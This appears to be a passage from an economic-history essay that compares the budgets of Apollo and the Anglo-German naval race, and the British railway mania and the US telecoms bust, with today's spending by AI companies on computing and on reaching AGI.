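| 1963 | $617 million | 0.6 per cent |
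| 1964 | $2,244 million | 1.9 per cent |
| 1965 | $2,615 million | 2.2 per cent |
| 1966 | $2,967 million | 2.2 per cent |
| 1967 | $2,916 million | 1.9 per cent |
| 1968 | $2,556 million | 1.4 per cent |
| 1969 | $2,025 million | 1.1 per cent |

These figures leave out most of the cost of buildings and staff. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the full cost from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or a little over 3 per cent of American GDP in 1966. Cotra's figure of 3.6 per cent for the four peak years alone therefore looks too high. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 per cent of GDP at their peaks.

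### Why Apollo's budget fell before the landing

Apollo's funding fell by almost a third between 1966 and 1969, before anyone had walked on the Moon. The landing may have become less valuable, other programmes may have needed the money, or Apollo may no longer have needed so much.

Congress first cut NASA's request in 1963, when the agency asked for $5.7 billion, about $2 billion more than the year before. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, the cut was more than 10 per cent, and Webb would no longer promise Congress a landing within the decade.

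The expected payoff may have mattered here. American officials had no solid evidence that the Soviets were trying to land on the Moon, and in September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint mission. Issues in Science and Technology's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* describes three reviews he ordered that year, the last of which considered cancelling Apollo but recommended continuing. However, scientists and liberals were also complaining that the money had better uses, and Apollo's own funding still more than tripled in fiscal 1964.

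Intelligence about the Soviet programme gives a better test of whether the payoff drove the budget. The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon* recounts that in January 1965 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were competitive. A CIA panel that October thought that, if the Soviets were racing at all, they were up to 18 months behind. Apollo's funding still rose by 13 per cent in the fiscal year that began between those dates, and fell by less than 2 per cent in the next. But neither estimate ruled out a Soviet surprise. The estimate reproduced in *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* put a Soviet landing in mid-to-late 1969 at the earliest, and most likely in 1970 or 1971.

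The largest argument over NASA's budget came that year, and it was mostly about the Vietnam War. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a tax increase to help pay for the war, and Congress wanted spending cuts in return. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, recalled in The Space Review's *Astronauts, guns, and butter* that they agreed on cuts of about $2.5 billion and that he proposed taking around $350 million of that from space. He had twice advised Johnson to let the Moon landing slip into the 1970s.

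Schultze doubted that sending people into space was worth the cost, but said the decision to go to the Moon was already "in concrete" and only the pace was still undecided. Johnson kept the deadline and accepted cuts elsewhere in NASA.

Congress cut $517 million from NASA's request of $5.1 billion for fiscal 1968, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Apollo lost only $50.5 million, or 2 per cent. Space science lost 22 per cent, the programme for using Apollo hardware after the landings lost 31 per cent, and Congress eliminated a planetary mission called Voyager. If Congress had cared less about beating the Soviets, Apollo should have been an obvious target for cuts. *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969* attributes Apollo's protection to its being "a commitment made but not yet achieved".

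Most of the fall in Apollo's own budget came from NASA's request, which was $370 million lower than Apollo's funding in the previous year. By then contractors had already designed and built much of the equipment, and the Planetary Society notes that development costs usually peak before flights begin. But the White House budget office reviewed NASA's requests before Congress saw them, so pressure from the Vietnam War may explain part of the lower request.

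So competing claims on the budget explain the cuts of 1967 better than a lower payoff from the landing does. The payoff probably mattered more for later projects. Once the United States was clearly ahead, a space station or a trip to Mars would add less to its prestige, and Congress was much readier to cut them. NASA's total appropriation for fiscal 1969 was $4.0 billion, nearly $600 million less than the year before (Physics Today).

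### Battleships and the budget of 1909

Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, was faster and had more heavy guns than any other battleship, and it made older ones look obsolete. It cost almost £1.8 million. Germany's first ships of this type cost about 37 million marks (£1.8 million) each, about 50% more than the German battleships before them. The largest British battleships of 1912 cost £2.5 million or more.

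Britain thought it was defending its survival, because it imported most of its wheat by sea. Germany's naval secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet strong enough that fighting it might leave Britain too weak to face other navies. He thought Britain would then avoid war and have to make concessions to Germany. This plan did not require Germany to match the British fleet.

The table gives approximate naval spending and the number of *capital ships* (dreadnoughts and the faster but more lightly armoured battlecruisers) in each year's programme. It leaves out ships that British colonies and dominions paid for.

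| Year | British spending | British capital ships | German spending | German capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | £31 million | 3 | £12 million | 2 |
| 1907 | £31 million | 3 | £14 million | 3 |
| 1908 | £32 million | 2 | £17 million | 4 |
| 1909 | £36 million | 8 | £20 million | 4 |
| 1910 | £40 million | 5 | £21 million | 4 |
| 1911 | £43 million | 5 | £22 million | 4 |
| 1912 | £44 million | 4 | £23 million | 2 |
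| 1913 | £49 million | 5 | £23 million | 3 |

Naval spending rose from a little over a fifth of British central government spending to about a quarter, and reached about 2 per cent of GDP in 1913. Germany's navy cost a little under 1 per cent of national income. Both navies took a larger share of their country's economy than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks.

Britain's Liberal government came to power wanting to spend less on the navy and more on social programmes, and it ordered only two capital ships in 1908. Then the Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 or even 21 by spring 1912. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, asked for six new ships, while David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Winston Churchill wanted four. The cabinet agreed to order four, plus another four if necessary, and it ordered the second four that summer. The Admiralty's estimate had led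 Britain to double its order, but in spring 1912 Germany had only nine capital ships and Britain had 15.

Lloyd George's budget of April 1909 had to close a gap of about £16 million, created largely by old-age pensions and battleships. He raised income tax and death duties on the rich and proposed new taxes on land. The House of Lords rejected the budget in November, forcing an election, and passed it only in April 1910. The dispute was about who should pay, and although it delayed the taxes by a year, the government borrowed in the meantime and kept building ships.

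### The tax that the Reichstag refused

Germany's constitution made naval expansion harder to pay for. The states kept the main direct taxes, such as income tax, and the central government relied heavily on customs duties and taxes on goods such as sugar and tobacco. Tirpitz had persuaded the Reichstag, the elected parliament, to pass laws that fixed the number of battleships and the age at which the navy would replace them. In 1908 an amendment lowered that age from 25 years to 20, which committed Germany to four capital ships a year until 1911 and two a year afterwards.

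The laws fixed how many ships the navy would build, but not their cost. By 1909 the government was borrowing heavily, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed new taxes, including an extension of inheritance tax to spouses and children. Conservative landowners and the Catholic Centre Party defeated the extension by eight votes that June. Bülow resigned, and the Reichstag raised most of the money from consumers and financial transactions instead.

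The refusal didn't stop any ships that the law had already promised, and Germany ordered four capital ships in each of 1909, 1910 and 1911, as planned. But the refusal made further expansion much harder. In 1911 Tirpitz tried to add six more ships and got three. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in March 1912 because the government would not pay for its new forces with the inheritance tax. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that Germany's economy could have supported larger armed forces and that its tax system and politics prevented this.

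Taxation was probably not the only factor. Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations with Britain. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limiting the fleets, but the talks failed, partly because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. The German army also wanted more men to face France and Russia.

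In 1913 the Reichstag approved a one-off wealth levy to pay for a much larger army. The levy was expected to raise about a billion marks, roughly twice the navy's annual budget. Parliament could therefore tax the rich when it thought the purpose important enough. But the Social Democrats, who favoured taxes on wealth, had become its largest party in the 1912 election, so the levy may reflect a change in parliament's membership as well as in its priorities.

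Germany may also have expected less from the race by then. Britain had shown that it would outbuild any German increase, and in 1912 Churchill, now in charge of the navy, promised a 60 per cent lead in dreadnoughts. A government maximising its expected payoff would slow down against a rival that kept outspending it, as in the Tullock contest. Finance, diplomacy and the army also gave Germany reasons to slow down. The slowdown therefore shows that a government's budget for a race can level off while its rival's keeps growing, but not that parliament alone set the limit.

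### What carries over to companies

A company's board, shareholders and lenders can block spending much as a parliament can, but its managers often have more control than Johnson or Tirpitz did. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and can spend what Meta earns, so his position is closer to Roosevelt's in 1942. In a company like that, the founder's own estimate of the payoff can determine the budget until the cash runs out. Lenders, like the Reichstag, can refuse new money even when the people running the project think it would be well spent.

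Germany's naval laws also resemble the developers' compute commitments. The Reichstag's refusal in 1909 most clearly affected the additional ships Tirpitz wanted, because the government had already promised the others. Similarly, investors who lose faith in Anthropic can't cancel the $276.2 billion it must pay its three cloud suppliers. Their doubts would first affect its next contract. Apollo's managers had to secure funding every year, so outside pressure could affect the program's budget much sooner.

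Competition from other spending matters most in companies with other businesses. Alphabet could use its chips for cloud customers or return more cash to shareholders, much as Johnson could spend money on Vietnam or on schools. Google's management gives AGI development first claim on computing, which protects that work as Congress protected Apollo. OpenAI has fewer competing uses for its money but has to raise more of it from outsiders.

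Congress approved money for the atomic bomb without knowing what it would buy because it trusted the army in wartime. Secrecy can make it harder for companies to raise money, because private investors can withhold it, as they did when the railway and telecoms booms ended. OpenAI's investors complained about opaque accounts, and some reduced their commitments.

A government needs majority support to fund a race, but it can then tax everyone to pay for it. A company needs only enough investors who believe in its plans. Most voters would probably refuse to fund a 2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion prize, but a few rich investors might be happy to. This makes it easier for a company to start a risky race, but harder to continue once the cost exceeds what those investors can provide, because it cannot tax anyone to make up the difference.

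Apollo also had a definite end. The United States won once its astronauts landed, and NASA could state in its 1973 budget proposal that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more money. AI developers sell models on the way to AGI and replace them every few months. Even if a rival reached AGI first, a developer would still have ordinary customers to keep, so it might go on spending long after losing the race that the hypothesis describes.

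Private spending on AI is already larger, as a share of GDP, than spending on these precedents was. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which today would be about $120 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together expect to spend about two thirds of that on computing in 2026, and Alphabet alone plans to spend $200 billion on capital projects. The government AGI programme that a congressional commission proposed in 2024 would have to be much larger than the Manhattan Project, relative to the economy, to outspend the companies. A programme that size would be too big to hide in an army budget, so Congress would have to vote for it knowingly.

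## Railways and telecoms: private booms and what ended them

In 1847 investors spent £43.9 million building railways in Britain, about 7.3 per cent of the country's GDP. This was more than twice what the government spent on the armed forces (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Almost all of the railway money came from private individuals who hoped to make a profit. Private investors also paid for the smaller American telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Unlike taxpayers, these investors could refuse to fund the next project.

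### Small deposits for large railways

A British railway company needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell the land along the route. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had only about 2,400 miles in service at the end of 1845. A government Railway Board had wanted to limit the number of schemes and plan a national network. But according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015), Parliament ignored more than a third of the Board's recommendations, and the Board closed in July 1845. That autumn, promoters proposed more than 1,200 new railways.

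Investors could buy shares in these companies by paying a deposit of about 10 per cent and promising to pay the rest in instalments, known as *calls*, when the company needed money for construction. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found that by the end of 1845, investors had promised £158.0 million to the new companies listed on the London Stock Exchange but had paid only £15.6 million. That was enough to finish about 18 of the 186 companies' railways.

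Small deposits also magnified profits. If a railway was worth 7 per cent more than it cost, an investor who had paid £10 towards a £100 share made £7, a gain of 70 per cent. New railway shares in 1845 gained an average of 107 per cent on their first day of trading. Campbell estimates that the gain would have been at most about 7 per cent if investors had paid the full price upfront.

| Year | Railway construction spending | Share of GDP | Railway revenue per mile |
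|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0 per cent | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4 per cent | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2 per cent | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3 per cent | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7 per cent | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2 per cent | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5 per cent | £1,918 |

These figures come from Odlyzko's tables. An older estimate by the economic historian Brian Mitchell puts the peak at 6.7 per cent of GDP.

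### What the forecasts promised

Government bonds paid about 3 per cent a year in the 1840s, and investors thought 5 per cent a good return on shares. They hoped for 10 per cent from railways because a few established lines already earned that much. Odlyzko calculates that to meet these hopes, the railways' total revenue would have had to rise from about £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That £60 million would have been more than 10 per cent of GDP, and as much as the government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

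The official forecasts for individual lines were more modest. Specialists called *traffic takers* counted the passengers and goods already using a route's roads and canals, and estimated how much of this traffic would move to the railway. This method had worked very well in the 1830s. For the lines of the 1840s, they forecast average profits of only about 7 per cent of the cost, which many investors thought was too cautious.

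Even those forecasts were too high. Construction cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of the expected 40 per cent. Suppose a line was expected to cost £100 and make a profit of £7 on revenue of £11.67. If revenue was 35 per cent lower and half of it went on running costs, the profit would be £3.79. The line would have cost £150, so the return would be about 2.5 per cent, less than a government bond paid.

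Investors had good reason to be optimistic. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) finds that an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was wildly speculative but made money for investors. Share prices fell in the panic of 1837, but construction kept growing until 1839, when it reached 2 per cent of GDP, and many of the lines did well.

### Whether investors were irrational

Odlyzko thinks investors in the 1840s suffered from a "collective hallucination". Anyone could have used public information and simple arithmetic to see that the country would not buy enough railway travel to make all the planned lines profitable. Yet critics mostly worried about where the money for construction would come from, and many assumed the finished railways would be profitable.

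Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, instead concluded that investors priced railways sensibly given what they expected, but predicted dividends well only in the short term and badly further ahead. Campbell compared the share prices of established railways with those of 22 other large companies in each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850. The railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but not after Campbell allowed for how much their dividends grew over the next few years.

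Both findings can be true, because an investor could have valued one established railway correctly for the next three years without noticing that the industry's combined plans were impossible. Campbell's main test also left out the new companies, which had no dividends yet. Odlyzko and Campbell agree that investors were badly wrong about the long run, which matters most for a technology that takes years to pay off.

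Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examined lists of the people who had promised money to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2 per cent of the capital, while merchants provided 31 per cent. This is a reason to be careful with the argument that America's technology companies must be investing wisely because they have in the past.

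Fear of competitors may also have driven the spending. The share of railway sections with no alternative route fell from 67 per cent in 1843 to 29 per cent in 1850. Campbell and Turner compare the established companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. They might all have been better off if nobody had expanded, but each would have lost traffic by standing still while its rivals built. A company could then sensibly build a line that it expected to lower its profits, because losing traffic to rivals would lower them more. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, objects that the established railways began the expansion themselves. If so, the threat from new companies cannot explain how it started.

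### Why railway construction fell

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. Parliament approved 70 per cent fewer miles in 1847 than in 1846, before the banking panic that autumn. Meanwhile, the companies were calling on shareholders to pay the money they had promised. Campbell studied 971 of these calls and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7 per cent relative to other railway shares in the week of a call. Over five weeks the average fall was only 4.7 per cent. This partial recovery suggests many shareholders were selling because they needed cash, even if they still believed in the railways.

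Some evidence counts against the idea that a lack of finance ended the boom. Odlyzko says the panic of 1847 had little effect on railway investment because investors still expected large profits. He says they gave up hope only in 1849, when companies cut their dividends sharply and the public learned about the misleading financial accounts of George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter.

But construction spending was already falling by then. It fell by a quarter in 1848, and that October several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned building. Spending fell partly because companies were finishing lines, but shareholders' difficulty in paying calls on their shares probably contributed too. So a shortage of cash seems to have slowed the boom before a loss of confidence ended it. Parliament approved only 8 miles of new line in 1850.

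### Telecoms and the lenders who sold the equipment

In 1996 Congress opened America's local telephone markets to competition, and better technology was making it much cheaper to send data through optical fibre. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the resulting investment boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter.

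Forecasts of internet traffic helped justify the spending. Executives at UUNET, the internet business of the telephone company WorldCom, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the executives' rate would have multiplied traffic by about 2,000, while the real rate multiplied it by about 8. A company that believed the executives could have built far more capacity than anyone would need.

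It is less clear how much of the network was wasteful. strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance* blames the bust on too many companies building duplicate networks. But *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies swapped and leased too much capacity among themselves, not that they built too much long-distance fibre. Adding up the networks that each company advertised would count some fibre several times.

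Many of the new companies had little revenue and relied on loans, some of them from the companies that sold them equipment, a practice called *vendor lending*. In 1998 the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a high-speed internet provider. Lucent could then report sales to a customer that might not otherwise have been able to buy the equipment. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt that April. PBS's *Boom and Bust* describes Winstar's failure as one among hundreds.

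According to Noam (2006), the world's telecoms companies had accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt. Their capital investment fell by half, the equipment industry collapsed, and telecoms research withered. Internet traffic continued to grow during the bust, but a company that could not pay interest from its revenue needed new loans to survive, so it failed when lenders stopped providing them. Lenders had good reason to stop, since sales were far below the forecasts. The withdrawal of credit therefore determined when spending fell, though the mistaken forecasts had made a fall likely.

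### How large the AI boom is by comparison

The table combines Odlyzko's British figures with American ones from Van Nieuwerburgh and Wachter and Wachter.

| Investment boom | Period | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1839 | 2.0 per cent |
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3 per cent |
| American railways | 1865 to 1890, yearly average | 2.4 per cent |
| American electrification | 1905 to 1925, yearly average | 1.1 per cent |
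| American telecoms | 1996 to 2003, yearly average | 0.8 per cent |
| American telecoms | Peak | 1.5 per cent |
| Capex of five AI hyperscalers | 2025 | 1.2 per cent |
| Capex of five AI hyperscalers | 2026, forecast | 2.4 per cent |
| Capex of five AI hyperscalers | 2027, estimate | 3.4 per cent |

The AI figures overstate the boom because they are the companies' worldwide capital spending, including on Amazon's warehouses, as a share of American GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues counted only American data centres and chip factories and got about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025. Even so, hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is probably a larger share of the economy than telecoms investment ever was, though a far smaller share than British railway investment in 1847.

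The AI developers themselves spend much less. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing bill for 2026 is about 0.25 per cent of American GDP.

The AI boom also differs in who pays for it. Alphabet and Microsoft have large, profitable businesses, while the new railway companies had no revenue until their lines opened. A fall in confidence would therefore hurt the hyperscalers less. OpenAI is more like the telecoms companies because it depends on new money from investors. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers resemble the railway shareholders' promises to pay calls, because only about 8 per cent of the amount committed is due within a year.

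AI companies are also using nearly all of their capacity, whereas much of the fibre from the telecoms boom lay unused for years. This is good evidence that current demand is real, but weaker evidence of demand for the data centres companies have yet to finish. British railways earned more per mile in 1845 than in 1844, but by 1848 they earned 27 per cent less per mile as new lines opened in less populated places.

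Finally, AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than railways. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a large AI data centre. If it loses a quarter of its value every year, as the Wachters assumed, less than a quarter is left after five years. A surplus of chips would therefore disappear faster than a surplus of railways, but companies would have to keep spending just to maintain their capacity, and the boom would leave less behind if it ended badly. The historians whom Harford (2025) consulted in *Are bubbles good, actually?* were less optimistic even about the railway boom than the people who often defend it by saying that Britain at least got its railways.

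### Expectations and finance

In both booms, expectations drove spending up and finance helped determine when it stopped. The new railway and telecoms companies spent far more than they earned, so their current revenue cannot explain the spending. Investors funded them because they expected large profits, and plans for new projects shrank when those expectations fell. This supports the directional version of the hypothesis.

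Railway spending was slow to respond to changed expectations. By October 1849 an index of railway share prices had fallen 64 per cent from its 1845 peak, but construction spending that year was still almost twice its 1845 level. Companies had started lines that would earn nothing until finished, so even disappointed investors had a reason to keep paying.

The proportional version does much worse. Share prices fell by 64 per cent, but the mileage Parliament approved fell by more than 99 per cent between 1846 and 1850. Share prices are only a rough measure of what investors expected from new lines, but it is hard to believe that the expected payoff fell as much as approvals did. The level version explains an abrupt stop more easily, because if the next line would earn less than it costs, the best number of new lines is zero, even if railways are still valuable.

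Railways became about as important as the enthusiasts had hoped. Promoters had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain had about 24,000 miles by the early 1920s. Railway revenue reached £109.4 million in 1905, well above the £60 million investors had counted on half a century earlier. But shareholders in the 1840s needed profits within a few years to keep paying for construction. An AI developer could similarly be right about the value of AGI and still have to cut its training budget because its investors would not wait.
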